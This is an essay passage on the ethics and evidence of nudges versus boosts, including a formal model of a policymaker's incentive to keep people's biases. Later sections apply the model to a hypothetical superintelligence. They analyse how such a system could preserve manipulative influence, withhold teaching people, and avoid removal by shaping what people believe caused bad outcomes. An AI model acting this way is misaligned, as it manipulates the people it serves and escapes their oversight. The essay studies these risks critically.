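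| 6. One approach could easily have unwanted side effects | Consider the other | Someone nudged towards a salad at lunch may feel free to eat more at dinner |

Hertwig treats the first four as conditions an intervention must meet to succeed, whatever its other advantages, and the last two as considerations to weigh against cost and other factors.

The second, third and fourth rules rest mainly on argument, and the trials do little to test them. The fifth is a prediction, and Hertwig says only that boosts should last longer "in theory". The evidence for this is mixed so far.

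The Stockholm trial also complicates the first rule. The researchers report that their interventions in general, including the nudge, produced savings only among students who scored above the median on both energy-saving competence and concern for the environment. A chart showing that you use more electricity than your neighbours doesn't help if you don't know how to use less or don't care. Hertwig's advice to nudge people who lack ability or motivation therefore fits defaults much better than nudges that people must act on. But Hertwig acknowledges that people who can't or won't learn a skill may also fail to opt out of a default that doesn't suit them.

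### The cost of learning, and who benefits

Boosts vary widely in how much effort they require. Hertwig describes a writing exercise that reduces exam nerves in under ten minutes, a 12-hour course that teaches first-year university women to resist sexual assault, and an app that parents anxious about mathematics used to do short problems with their children at bedtime. After a school year, those children were almost three months ahead of a comparison group, but only because their families had kept using the app.

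Hertwig sees an advantage in people choosing their own boosts, because a boost then reaches only those who want the skill, while a default can affect people it doesn't suit. But the Stockholm results suggest that a voluntary boost could widen the gap between the people who choose it and everyone else, because those who choose it may already be fairly skilled.

Other trials suggest the opposite. In Franklin and colleagues' American study, the people who had chosen badly at the start gained most from the boost, and some who had chosen well did slightly worse after it. The Dominican rule-of-thumb course had its clearest advantage over standard accounting training among the owners with the weakest business practices. *Combining nudges and boosts to increase precautionary saving* (2022) tested adding several nudges and boosts to a bank's application form for savings accounts, along with an electronic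 message explaining how risks add up over time. Between 25 and 40 percent more people opened an account, and some of the effects were concentrated in low-income households. Because the trial combined nudges and boosts, it could not separate their effects.

These differences may depend on how much initiative a boost requires. Franklin's participants couldn't continue without finishing the lesson, and the bank's customers met the boosts while they were already dealing with the bank. The students in Stockholm had to keep deciding to scan another sticker. If this is right, short, well-timed boosts can help less skilled people, but boosts that depend on repeated effort tend to favour people who are already skilled and motivated. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few very different studies, and no trial has tested it directly.

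### Which limits would a superintelligence remove?

A superintelligence that tutored everyone cheaply could also fit each lesson to what a person already knew, which might stop the gains from going mainly to the skilled. It could also teach people just before they made a decision. Hertwig notes that financial education seems to work better when it comes "just in time" for a particular decision than when people have to remember it for years.

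Better tailoring would also make nudges fit people's goals more closely. That would weaken Hertwig's second rule, except where people hadn't yet worked out what they wanted.

People would still need the time and willingness to learn. The tips in Stockholm were free and took seconds to open, and students got a weekly email about new ones, but interest had mostly faded by spring. More engaging lessons might hold people's attention longer. A superintelligence could also enrol everyone by default and let them opt out, which would probably reach many more people. But it would then be relying on inertia to get them to learn, and participation would be voluntary only in the sense that staying in an automatic pension plan is.

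## Is a boost more respectful of autonomy than a nudge?

The trials give no general reason to expect boosts to work better than nudges, so much of the case for boosting is ethical. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosting respects autonomy more than nudging does, where autonomy is a person's ability to shape their life by their own values and choices. Autonomy comes in degrees, and an influence can reduce it without forcing anyone.

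### From cooperation to autonomy

The argument has four steps:

1. A boost works only if the person cooperates, because nobody learns a skill without taking part.
2. People can't cooperate with something they don't know about, so a boost has to be visible.
3. Cooperating also takes judgement, because people must decide whether to learn the skill and when to use it.
4. An influence that works through people's judgement respects their autonomy more than one that can work without it.

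A default, by contrast, works on people who do nothing. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff add that someone who chooses to learn a skill probably wants that skill, while a successful nudge may reveal little about what people want. In the two pension plans compared earlier, many employees saved the default percentage, whatever it was, which is poor evidence of how much they wanted to save.

Long-term boosts depend on cooperation, since a tutorial on natural frequencies can't teach anyone who ignores it. But a short-term boost, such as printing "9 of 98" on a clinic's leaflet, requires patients only to read it. Grüne-Yanoff (2021), in *Boosts*, uses a narrower definition, under which the boost in this case is training people to translate one format into another, so that they can see how the same risk looks different in each. Picking the format for them is closer to a nudge. This definition strengthens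 the argument from cooperation but limits it to fewer interventions.

People can also cooperate with a boost without having consented to it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that a school would curtail its students' autonomy by making boosts part of a compulsory curriculum. A student in such a class might cooperate by listening, doing the exercises and learning the skill, without having been free to refuse.

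Compulsory teaching may still be good for autonomy in the long run. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch distinguishes autonomy as part of a good life from autonomy as a limit on what others may do to us. A compulsory course on understanding risk could increase people's autonomy in the first sense while overriding it in the second. Many people accept this for children, who can't yet judge which skills they will need. But a superintelligence would know better than any adult which skills were worth having, so if superior knowledge were enough to justify compulsion, it would be justified in compelling adults too.

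The visibility of a boost doesn't guarantee that learners know why they are being taught. The German students who used an investment simulator knew that they were using it, but if a bank had picked it to sell more share funds, they could not have discovered this from the simulator itself. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff similarly note that employees may know that their employer enrolled them by default without understanding how this affects what they do. They define boosts as having no hidden aims, but the designer has to meet that condition, and people's cooperation doesn't prove that the designer has met it.

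People also don't always exercise judgement at the moment they act. The pupil who plans to put her phone in the hall uses her judgement when she makes the plan, and later reacts more or less automatically. This seems compatible with autonomy. But employees who join Save More Tomorrow also decide once and then stay in it through inertia, so a nudge that people sign up for can engage their judgement in much the same way.

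### What is wrong with a helpful nudge?

If a nudge leaves every option open and moves people towards something they want, it isn't obvious why they would object. A common answer is that nudges exploit irrational tendencies, and some philosophers make this part of the definition. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, objects that defining nudges this way assumes the moral criticism instead of arguing for it.

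Parmer describes a nudge as a feature of the surroundings that lets people use a heuristic they already tend to use. Suppose a company puts fruit at the entrance to its cafeteria and cookies at the far end, below waist level. An employee who takes the first thing that is good enough will leave with an apple. She has saved time and got something she likes, and she could have walked on if she particularly wanted a cookie. Defaults can work similarly. Many people seem to follow the rule of leaving things as they are when they don't know enough to make an informed choice. For someone who doesn't understand a pension form, that may be the most sensible thing to do. Parmer concludes that people can reason well while being nudged, provided the heuristic is a good one and they can drop it when they see a better way to decide.

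Levy (2019), in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink*, goes further and argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, which they take in through mental mechanisms built to respond to such reasons. On this view, refusing to nudge threatens autonomy because it deprives people of good reasons for acting.

Parmer is sympathetic but thinks Levy needs to explain more about these mechanisms. A tobacco advert can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy treats such cases as the mechanism misfiring, but to know when it has misfired we need an independent account of how it should work. Levy's defence is most convincing when the nudge carries information. If people take a default as a recommendation, and whoever set it was competent and meant well, the default gives them a reason to accept it. The defence is much less convincing for the order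 of television channels, because listing a station at number 2 instead of number 150 is no evidence that its programmes are better.

Showing that nudged people can reason well doesn't remove every worry about autonomy. Parmer points out that a designer can use people's good reasoning to steer them toward the designer's own ends. For example, a pension provider might know that sensible savers keep the default when they can't understand the alternatives. It could then describe the alternatives unclearly and make its most profitable fund the default. Savers would be following a reasonable rule, and the provider would be exploiting it. Boosts are open to the same abuse, since a designer who has taught people a skill can often predict how they will use it.

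Enoch argues that a nudge can reduce autonomy even when it exploits no weakness and the designer wants only to help. He explains this by separating two things that people value as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what one does, and non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. A dieter who gives in to a dessert has the final say but acts against a commitment. If the dieter's son takes the dessert away, the dieter keeps to the diet but no longer has the final say.

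Suppose a diner keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting. The cafeteria owner knows this and puts the bacon away from eye level, and the diner doesn't take any. Both values seem intact, since the diner had the final say and kept to a deep commitment, but Enoch argues that the right connection between them is missing. Full autonomy requires that people live by their commitments because they are in control. Similarly, an archer who is skilled but hits the target by luck achieves less than one who hits it through skill. A good explanation of why the diner took no bacon has to mention where the owner put it.

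This account gives some support to boosts. If the diner had learned to make if-then plans and decided, "If I see bacon, I will go to the salad counter," we could explain the choice by the diner's own plan. Enoch says that boosts "done well" may leave autonomy fully intact.

But on this account, the designer's reasons also matter. Enoch accepts that every choice has many causes, including the temperature of the room and where the dishes happen to be. If the owner had moved the bacon only to increase profits, without meaning to influence the diner, its position would be one more background cause. The explanation of the diner's choice has to include the owner because the owner moved the bacon to influence the diner. By the same reasoning, it would have to include someone who taught the diner a technique to produce a particular choice. Boosts would then have an advantage over nudges only when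 the teacher wasn't trying to produce a particular choice.

One difficulty is that what counts as a good explanation depends on context, as Enoch acknowledges. We don't usually mention oxygen when we explain a fire, because we take it for granted. If a superintelligence arranged every shop, menu and form, people might come to take its influence for granted too and leave it out when explaining their choices. That would hardly restore their autonomy, so the account can't depend only on what people find worth mentioning.

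### What the designer has to know

Another argument for boosts is that their designers need to know less about what is good for people. Grüne-Yanoff (2018), in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective*, assumes that what is good for people depends on their own considered attitudes. A nudge can change people's behaviour without their understanding or approval, so anyone who proposes one must show that people are making a mistake, that the nudge would leave them better off, and that the way it works doesn't spoil the benefit. A boost needs people's understanding and approval, so its designer can leave these judgements to them.

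Grüne-Yanoff later illustrated the problem with an imaginary employee, Larry, who refuses to save more today but would agree to save more next year. The Save More Tomorrow plan would probably raise his savings. But he may be expecting a large inheritance, or know that he will die young, in which case refusing was no mistake. The plan could also disrupt any method he already has for controlling his spending, or he may resent it and lose trust in the government. A policymaker nudging thousands of people usually can't check each of them for such problems, as a doctor can by asking a patient about allergies before prescribing a drug.

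Laura, by contrast, is offered a course on translating relative risks into counts, and later must choose between two drugs. She decides whether to attend, whether to accept what the course teaches, and whether to apply it to the drugs. At each point she can use knowledge about herself that the designer lacks. The designer needs to know only that some people in some situations make the mistake the course corrects, and that the course would be useful and wanted on average, without undermining skills people already have.

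Grüne-Yanoff doesn't claim that this makes boosts harmless. People can be wrong about which skills they need, and some may be annoyed at being told they make mistakes. Boosts are still paternalistic on this account, because someone else has decided that people would be better off with them. Researchers can sometimes learn enough about people's goals and errors to justify a nudge.

Designers of boosts may need to know somewhat more than Grüne-Yanoff suggests. A learner often can't tell in advance whether a lesson will help, so has to rely on the designer's judgement. In the American gambling study, the lesson seems to have led some people who already chose well to choose slightly worse, at least by the researchers' standard.

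A superintelligence could remove much of the nudger's disadvantage. It might know whether Larry expected an inheritance, how he controlled his spending and how he would react to the plan. It could then nudge him only if he was making a mistake by his own standards. If Larry had settled goals, he would know little that the superintelligence didn't.

But Larry's goals may not be settled. He may prefer spending when he thinks about this month and saving when he thinks about next year. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, whose 2020 book Grüne-Yanoff is answering, argue that when someone seems to have two conflicting sets of preferences, there is no basis for calling either the true one. Grüne-Yanoff suggests that a preference about preferences might help, as when Larry wishes that he wanted to save. If he has no such preference, a designer who nudges him towards saving is making part of the decision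 for him, however much it knows. A boost can leave more of that decision to Larry, but the choice of boost still matters, because a lesson in imagining his future self would probably favour saving.

Larry would also have trouble checking what a superintelligence claimed to know about him. If it was mistaken or dishonest, having to make the same three decisions as Laura would give him some chance to notice and stop, while a default might take effect before he had thought about it. Knowing what people want doesn't answer Enoch's objection either, since the cafeteria owner knew exactly what the diner wanted.

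### Can we judge an intervention by its type?

Sims and Müller (2019), in *Nudge versus Boost: A Distinction Without a Normative Difference*, argue that policymakers cannot, without circular reasoning, settle the ethics of an intervention by classifying it as a boost or a nudge. They consider distinguishing the two by paradigm examples and by causal mechanisms, and conclude that neither approach lets us infer from an intervention's type whether it is permissible.

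Classifying interventions by comparing them with clear examples could become circular. A frequency tutorial is clearly a boost, and placing fruit at eye level is clearly a nudge. A sticker reminding drivers to open the car door with the far hand resembles the tutorial because its aim is visible, but it also changes the surroundings, as the fruit does. To classify the sticker, we have to decide which similarity counts. If we choose visibility because we think it matters morally, we have assumed what the classification was supposed to establish.

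Sorting by mechanism looks more promising, because how an intervention works is a factual matter. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff say that nudges use people's mental processes as they are, while boosts develop them. But this distinction doesn't match a moral difference. The diners who got into the habit of eating fruit never agreed to that change, and drivers who follow a GPS have consented to its help but don't become more competent. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's definition does exclude the diners' habit, because it requires that a boost be visible and that people be free to decline it. But we then have to find out whether an intervention treats people properly before we can call it a boost.

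A definition can have moral conditions built into it and still be useful, as the definition of "informed consent" does. But a hospital can't show that it obtained informed consent just by producing a form with those words at the top. Sims and Müller accept that boosts could still be more acceptable than nudges in most cases. They deny only that calling an intervention a boost or a nudge is enough to show that it is permissible, and they end by suggesting better ways to approach the moral issues.

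Bovens (2025) reaches a similar view more bluntly in *The ethics of boost*. Bovens thinks that academics invented labels such as "nudge" and "boost" for marketing, and that these labels are little help in moral analysis. Instead, we have to look at the details of a policy and the setting in which a government uses it.

One of Bovens's examples shows why. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) recommends longer family meals, based on an experiment in which children ate more fruit and vegetables when the meal lasted 50 percent longer. Bovens accepts for the sake of argument that this makes the meal healthier, but points out that only the parent who plans it has gained a skill. The children eat differently because someone changed their surroundings, just as they might if the parent served dinner on smaller plates. The same intervention is therefore a boost for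 the parent and a nudge for the children. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff had similarly noticed that the bedtime mathematics app can help parents steer their children. If we ask only whether the parent's autonomy is intact, we overlook the children, whose behaviour the intervention is meant to change.

Bovens also worries that boosting draws attention away from unjust conditions. Families in poor areas may have no nearby shop that sells fresh food, and parents may have little energy left to cook. Teaching these parents to plan better meals could respect their autonomy and still leave them with few good choices.

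Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, agree that labels can oversimplify, but say that they help policymakers find possible solutions and see the values behind those solutions. They also stress that boosting is one tool among many and is no argument against seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes. They argue that boosts fit the principle of respect for human agency better than nudges, which are based on resignation to people's limitations rather than recognition of their potential to improve. They say the habit of describing the public as deficient damaged trust in health authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic.

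The reply makes a reasonable case for keeping the labels, but doesn't show that they can settle moral questions. If the designers are researchers who take the definition seriously, the fact that something is a boost may be decent evidence that it is acceptable. The evidence is weaker if the designers stand to gain from the label, because they can choose interventions that look like boosts but serve their own ends.

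The point about people's potential is also harder to apply to a superintelligence. It would be correct to regard people as much less capable than itself, but it could still respect their right to decide. Enoch likewise rejects the idea that paternalism is wrong because of what the paternalist believes about people's competence.

### Visibility, consent, reasoning and refusal

If knowing whether an intervention is a boost or a nudge doesn't tell us how well it respects autonomy, we need to look at the features that were supposed to make boosts better. The table compares boosts and nudges on four of these features.

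| Intervention | Is the aim visible? | Did the person agree? | Does it work through reasoning? | Is it easy to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit at eye level, unannounced (nudge) | No | No | A little | Yes |
| Automatic pension enrolment, announced (nudge) | Yes | No, though they can leave | Partly, if they take it as advice | Yes, if they pay attention |
| Save More Tomorrow (nudge) | Yes | Yes | Mainly when they join | Yes |
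| "9 of 98" on a leaflet (short-term boost) | Not always | No | Yes | Not once they have read it |
| Voluntary frequency tutorial (long-term boost) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory course in the same skill | Yes | No | Yes | No, though they needn't use the skill |

Visibility matters mostly because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about and are unlikely to resist it. But many nudges would work just as well if people knew about them, and a designer can announce a default as easily as a training course. Visibility is therefore a reason to prefer boosts to hidden nudges, but only a weak reason to prefer them to open ones.

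Consent matters more, because it can make an otherwise intrusive influence acceptable. A diner who asked the cafeteria owner to hide the bacon would have little to complain about, since hiding it would be part of the diner's own plan. Consent only has this effect if people know the purpose of the influence as well as that it exists. But consent doesn't reliably distinguish boosts from nudges. Employees agree to join Save More Tomorrow, which is a nudge, while pupils don't agree to take a compulsory course, even if it teaches the same skill as a voluntary one.

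Boosts and nudges differ most clearly in their use of reasoning. Someone who learns to turn probabilities into counts has to understand the method, and can then use it to question what others say, including the teacher. Nudges don't usually give people this ability. But Parmer and Levy show that nudged people may be reasoning too, and Parmer's discussion of manipulation shows that reasoning well doesn't protect people from a designer who has anticipated how they will reason.

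Ease of refusal seems at first not to separate nudges from boosts, since both definitions require it. Parmer draws on the philosopher Yashar Saghai, who holds that an influence is a nudge only if the person can easily resist it. Bovens also thinks nudges should be transparent and easy to resist, to protect people who object to them.

A default still differs from a voluntary course in how it affects people who do nothing. The default applies to them, which works in the designer's favour, while the course leaves them alone, whether they never wanted it or would have benefited but didn't get round to it. This is one of the clearest advantages boosts have in respecting autonomy, but it comes from how the designer offers them rather than from the skill they teach. An employer could give a pension plan the same advantage by asking employees to opt in.

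## Would a superintelligence have reason to boost people instead of nudging them?

An employer who asks staff to opt in to a pension plan loses those who would have stayed in if enrolled automatically but never sign up. A designer needs a reason to accept that loss, and teaching people to decide well could reduce its influence even further. *Nudge Versus Boost: Agency Dynamics under Libertarian Paternalism* (Hertwig and Ryall, 2020) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a policymaker who could cure a person's bias permanently and for free might still leave it in place, because the bias would be useful later.

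### A diner, a policymaker and two cafeterias

The model has a decision maker with a lasting bias and a policymaker whose goals may differ from the decision maker's. Each decision involves four quantities that can be either 1 or −1.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the cafeteria example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The action that is best for the decision maker | 1 if the diner has burned a lot of calories and needs a large meal, −1 if a light meal would be better |
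| y | The action the policymaker would prefer | 1 for a large meal, −1 for a light one |
| φ (phi) | The context | 1 for an ordinary cafeteria, −1 for one that puts healthy food in front |
| a | The action the decision maker takes | 1 for a large meal, −1 for a light one |

The decision maker's payoff is a × x and the policymaker's is a × y, so each gets 1 when the action matches what they want and −1 when it doesn't. Both see the context, but neither knows x or y for certain, so they have to estimate the probabilities from the context. The decision maker is biased if mistaken beliefs about these probabilities lead to the wrong choice in at least one context. Hertwig and Ryall assume that experience never corrects those beliefs.

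In Hertwig and Ryall's model, the policymaker knows the true probabilities and can nudge, boost or do nothing. A nudge makes the decision maker respond as if the context were different. A boost gives the decision maker the true probabilities immediately, permanently and at no cost, and nudges that rely on the decision maker's bias then stop working. Hertwig and Ryall deliberately made the boost free, since a policymaker who turns down a free boost is even less likely to pay for one.

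Their main example is a diner who sits at a desk most of the day and needs a light meal 80 percent of the time. He tries to pick a cafeteria that suits his needs and thinks he succeeds 90 percent of the time, but he really succeeds 60 percent of the time. Over 100 days, his needs and his choice of cafeteria combine like this:

| | Healthy cafeteria | Ordinary cafeteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
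| Needs a light meal | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Needs a large meal | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Left alone, he eats a light meal in the healthy cafeteria and a large one in the ordinary cafeteria. He is right on 48 days in the first and 12 in the second, or 60 in total. His mistake is to treat being in the ordinary cafeteria as a good sign that he needs a large meal. He thinks the chance is 69 percent when he is there, but it is 12 out of 44, or 27 percent. He would do better to eat a light meal every day, which would be right on 80 days.

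A policymaker who wants what is best for the diner can either give every cafeteria the healthy layout, so that he always eats lightly, or teach him his true odds, so that he chooses the light meal himself wherever he eats. Either way, the diner makes the right choice 80 percent of the time, and his average payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

Proposition 1 generalises this. Boosting always gives the decision maker the best achievable result, which is true by design because the boost is free and always works. When the policymaker's goals are nearly the same as the decision maker's, nudging can do just as well, provided that the decision maker's choices change with the context. (As published, the proposition calls for a different nudge in each context, but the cafeteria example needs the same nudge in both. The argument requires only that the policymaker can bring about the better action in each.)

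Nudging can't help a diner whose choices don't depend on the context. Hertwig and Ryall imagine a second diner who wrongly believes he needs a large meal 80 percent of the time. He orders one everywhere and is right on only 20 days in 100. Rearranging the food makes no difference to him, but a boost would make him right on 80.

The result changes when the policymaker's goals conflict with the diner's. A third diner has no bias and, if left alone, picks the right cafeteria on 90 of 100 days. But spinach growers have lobbied the policymaker, and spinach comes only with the light meal, so the policymaker gives every cafeteria the healthy layout. The diner is now right on 80 days. By Proposition 2, which covers a single decision, a policymaker is willing to boost in a given context only if the action that is probably best for the decision maker is also the one the policymaker probably prefers.

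### The option value of a bias

Hertwig and Ryall then move from one-off decisions to decisions that repeat indefinitely, with a new context each time. The policymaker values a payoff in the next period at δ (delta) times the same payoff today. A patient policymaker has a δ close to 1, and in the model δ is always at least 0.5.

Suppose the policymaker's and the decision maker's goals agree in one context and conflict in the other. Let A be the policymaker's expected payoff from getting its way in the context where their goals agree, multiplied by how often that context arises. Let C be the same quantity for the context where they conflict. If nudges work in both contexts, the policymaker can always get its way and averages A + C per period. After a boost, the decision maker does what the policymaker wants only where their goals agree, so the average falls to A − C. Boosting therefore lowers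 the policymaker's average payoff by 2C in every later period.

This gives Proposition 3, that the policymaker never boosts if nudges work in both contexts and goals conflict in exactly one. Even when the policymaker and the person have the same goal and a boost would achieve it, a nudge would achieve it too and leave the policymaker free to nudge or boost later. A boost would permanently end the policymaker's ability to nudge. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices available "option value."

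Even a small conflict between their goals can lead the policymaker to nudge. If the two parties agreed on 99 decisions out of 100 and every decision mattered equally to the policymaker, its average payoff would be 1 from nudging and 0.98 after a boost. Such a small difference can be decisive because the policymaker in this model values a boost only for the choices that follow from it. If the goals agreed in every context, nudging and boosting would tie, and Hertwig and Ryall simply assume that an indifferent policymaker will boost.

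### When the nudge doesn't work

The policymaker has more reason to boost if nudges fail in the context where goals agree. It then has to choose between getting its way there, which takes a boost, and getting its way in the other context, which takes a nudge. According to Proposition 4, the policymaker boosts when that context first arises if

δ ≤ A ÷ C

An impatient policymaker will take the benefit of a boost today and care less about the influence it loses later.

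Hertwig and Ryall illustrate this with an elderly man whose symptoms could mean colon cancer or colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Of 1,000 patients like him, 50 have cancer and 950 have colitis. A test gives the correct diagnosis 90 percent of the time for either disease.

| | Test indicates cancer | Test indicates colitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Has colitis | 95 | 855 | 950 |

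The patient distrusts conventional medicine and wants it only if he has cancer. He neglects the base rate, so he thinks a cancer result means a 90 percent chance of cancer, when the true chance is 45 out of 140, or 32 percent. If nobody intervenes, he follows the test, and his treatment fits his disease and his preferences 90 percent of the time. After a boost, he would choose natural methods whatever the result, and his treatment would fit 95 percent of the time.

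The policymaker has different priorities. It usually wants colitis patients to take a drug for the disease, because the drug brings remission in 70 percent of cases. But it almost never wants to pay for cancer treatment in patients this old, because the treatment is expensive and barely extends their lives. The policymaker and a well-informed patient therefore both lean towards natural methods when the test indicates cancer, but they disagree when it indicates colitis.

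If nudges worked for both results, the policymaker could hand out glossy brochures about the colitis drug and ask cancer patients whether they really wanted to put their families through the ordeal of treatment. Patients would then be right only 10 percent of the time. The policymaker's average payoff would be 0.34, compared with −0.33 after a boost.

Suppose nobody can talk the patient out of cancer treatment, because he believes he will probably die without it. When the test indicates cancer, the policymaker prefers natural methods only slightly, by 52 percent to 48, which gives an expected payoff of 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04. The test indicates cancer 14 percent of the time, so A is 0.04 × 0.14 = 0.0056. When the test indicates colitis, the policymaker prefers the drug by 70 percent to 30, and C is 0.40 × 0.86 = 0.344. A/C is therefore about 0.02. Since δ is never below 0.5, the policymaker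 never boosts.

The published inequality contains a slip, because it multiplies today's payoff by the probability of today's context, which has already arisen. Correcting this gives a different condition, in which s is the policymaker's expected payoff today if the patient chooses as it prefers:

δ ≤ s ÷ (s + C − A)

With s at 0.04, the threshold rises to about 0.11, which is still far below 0.5. (The corrected condition applies when C is larger than A. Otherwise the policymaker boosts however patient it is.)

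Another weakness of the medical example is that its model counts every mistake as equally bad. The "right" choice for a patient with a 32 percent chance of fatal cancer is therefore to decline treatment, because he probably has colitis. Many real patients would sensibly want treatment at those odds. The option value of the nudge doesn't depend on this assumption, but the figure of 95 percent correct choices does.

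The policymaker in this example need not be selfish. Hertwig and Ryall point out that it may sincerely believe the patient will be glad he took the drug. It would still be acting against his interests as he defines them.

### The threat of removal

People can sometimes get rid of a policymaker who serves them badly. To see whether this threat leads to more boosting, Hertwig and Ryall considered a policymaker who serves for three periods and then receives a bonus, L, if the decision maker is satisfied. The bonus could represent re-election. In this version, nudges work in both contexts, and the policymaker's and decision maker's goals conflict in both.

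The decision maker can't tell a harmful nudge from bad luck, but keeps a score, adding 1 for each good result and subtracting 1 for each bad one. The policymaker gets the bonus if the final score is zero or higher. A boost earns the decision maker's trust, so it adds 1 to the score in that period and in every later one, whatever the results. Let η (eta) be the policymaker's expected payoff from a period of nudging, so that a period after a boost is worth −η. Let α (alpha) be the chance that a nudged decision maker gets a good result anyway. Proposition 5 then gives the policymaker's best move for as long as it hasn't yet boosted:

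| Period | Score so far | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nudge |
| 2 | 1 | Nudge |
| 2 | −1 | Boost if δ²(1 − α)L ≥ 2η[1 + δ(1 − α)], otherwise nudge |
| 3 | 2 or −2 | Nudge |
| 3 | 0 | Boost if δ(1 − α)L ≥ 2η, otherwise nudge |

The policymaker always nudges in the first period because it can still make up for one bad result. In the last period it nudges if the score is 2, since the bonus is safe, or −2, since the bonus is lost. It boosts only when doing so could affect the bonus and the bonus is large enough.

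For example, when δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and η = 0.8, the policymaker never boosts if the bonus is below about 2. With a bonus of 3, it boosts only if one of the first two results is good and the other is bad, which happens 18 percent of the time. With a bonus of 5, it boosts after the first bad result, so the decision maker gets a boost in 99 percent of terms, but only after at least one period of being nudged against their interests.

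Patience makes a policymaker more likely to boost here, the reverse of its effect in Proposition 4, because the reward for boosting comes at the end of the term. Hertwig and Ryall also remark that a politician with a short horizon might boost because the loss of influence would fall on a successor. In each case, the choice depends on whether the policymaker will still be in power when it would next want to use the nudge.

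### A designer that means well and is wrong

The problem remains when a well-meaning policymaker has biases of its own. Hertwig and Ryall drop y from the model, so both parties receive a × x and want the same thing, but they let the policymaker hold mistaken beliefs about x.

If the policymaker shares the decision maker's bias, it does nothing, because the decision maker's choices look right to it. If it has a different bias, it may nudge people towards the wrong action. For every harmful nudge that a policymaker with conflicting goals would choose, some mistaken belief would lead a well-meaning policymaker to choose it too. For example, the policymaker under pressure from the spinach growers wants diners to eat a light meal 99 percent of the time. A well-meaning policymaker that wrongly believed diners needed a light meal that often would arrange the cafeterias the same way. The diners couldn't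 tell the two apart by their behaviour, and neither policymaker would have a reason to stop.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can be designers of this kind. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that the language models tested were far more overconfident than people of similar accuracy. Receiving a model's input made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. An adviser with that bias would have trouble noticing it in others.

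An AI can also misread what people want. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that some biases in language models arise because the models wrongly infer what people prefer from how they behave. If so, scientific studies of human bias could make the models more biased, even though the studies describe the behaviour as a mistake. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such errors, but if it did misjudge what was good for people, it could apply the same mistake to everyone at once.

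### Does the model fit a superintelligence?

Hertwig and Ryall don't discuss AI, so applying their model to a superintelligence goes beyond what they claim. Still, some of their assumptions fit a superintelligence better than a government. The model assumes that boosts are free, which is unrealistic for a government but less so for a superintelligence. It also requires knowing people's beliefs and the true probabilities, which a superintelligence could come close to doing.

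A superintelligence might also be able to nudge people in almost any context. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) argues that if people routinely make decisions through AI, it may be able to nudge them in any area of life. In that case Proposition 3 would apply, and even a slight conflict of goals would rule out boosting.

If some nudges failed, patience would matter. A superintelligence that expected to last for centuries might value next year's influence almost as much as this year's. As δ approaches 1, both versions of Proposition 4 reduce to the same rule: boost only if A is at least as large as C. A superintelligence that mostly agreed with people might meet that condition. However, it might not be patient. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites studies in which language models discounted future rewards more heavily than people did, though these studies are weak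 evidence about what a superintelligence would value.

The threat of removal would probably restrain a superintelligence less than it restrains a politician. If nobody could remove it, the bonus L would be close to zero, and under Proposition 5 it would have no reason to boost people. Even if people could remove it, they would have to notice that it was serving them badly. The decision maker in the model keeps an honest score, but a superintelligence that supplied most of people's information could lead them to blame a bad result on themselves or on bad luck.

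The model therefore predicts that a superintelligence with even slightly different goals would leave people's biases alone, but several assumptions behind this prediction are doubtful.

In the model, the decision maker has a single bias, so a boost takes away the policymaker's only means of influence. Real people can be influenced in many ways. A literature review in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) identified 68 nudging strategies. Not all of them would work on the same choice, but suppose that ten did. A superintelligence could then teach people to resist nine of them and still get what it wanted with the tenth, so it would refuse only the last boost. The model therefore underestimates how much boosting we might see, but a superintelligence that boosted people generously could still keep all its power over their choices.

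The model also allows only one possible boost. It gives the decision maker the true probabilities as well as the skill to use them, and it makes the person immune to later influence, neither of which a lesson could do. A patient who can turn percentages into counts may still get the base rate from the superintelligence, which could influence the decision through that figure. The superintelligence could also choose which of many skills to teach, and would favour those that reduce its influence least.

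Skills can fade too, as they did among the students who learned Bayes' rule. If a designer taught a skill that faded, its nudge would eventually work again, so the designer would lose less by boosting than it does in the model.

Hertwig and Ryall also make the policymaker choose between nudging and boosting, whereas Hertwig and colleagues would combine boosts with other tools. A superintelligence could enrol people in a pension plan by default and also teach them how to judge it. If they then left the plan when it didn't suit them, the default would do less harm. But a designer that wanted to preserve the default's influence would still have the same reason not to teach them.

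Finally, the model assumes that nudges work completely wherever they work at all. The nudges in government trials had only a small effect on average, so the option to use them again would usually be worth little. A superintelligence's nudges might be much stronger, and the stronger they were, the more it would lose by boosting people.

### What reason to boost is left?

These doubts weaken the case that a superintelligence would refuse to boost people, but they don't give it a reason to boost them. Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence might not have one, because nudging and boosting would give equally good results if it knew what was best for people and cared only about whether they chose it. It would have a reason to prefer boosting only if it valued something about boosting besides the choices it leads to, or doubted its own judgement.

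A superintelligence might value people's autonomy for its own sake. We can model this as an extra payoff, v, that the policymaker gains in every period in which the decision maker chooses without the bias. A very patient policymaker would then boost if v were larger than 2C, the payoff it loses per period by boosting. In the example where goals agreed on 99 decisions out of 100, v would only have to exceed 0.02. But a superintelligence that gave autonomy a small fixed value would boost people where little was at stake and keep nudging them where it disagreed with them most. Valuing autonomy would protect people in serious disagreements only if the superintelligence valued it very highly or refused to trade it off at all.

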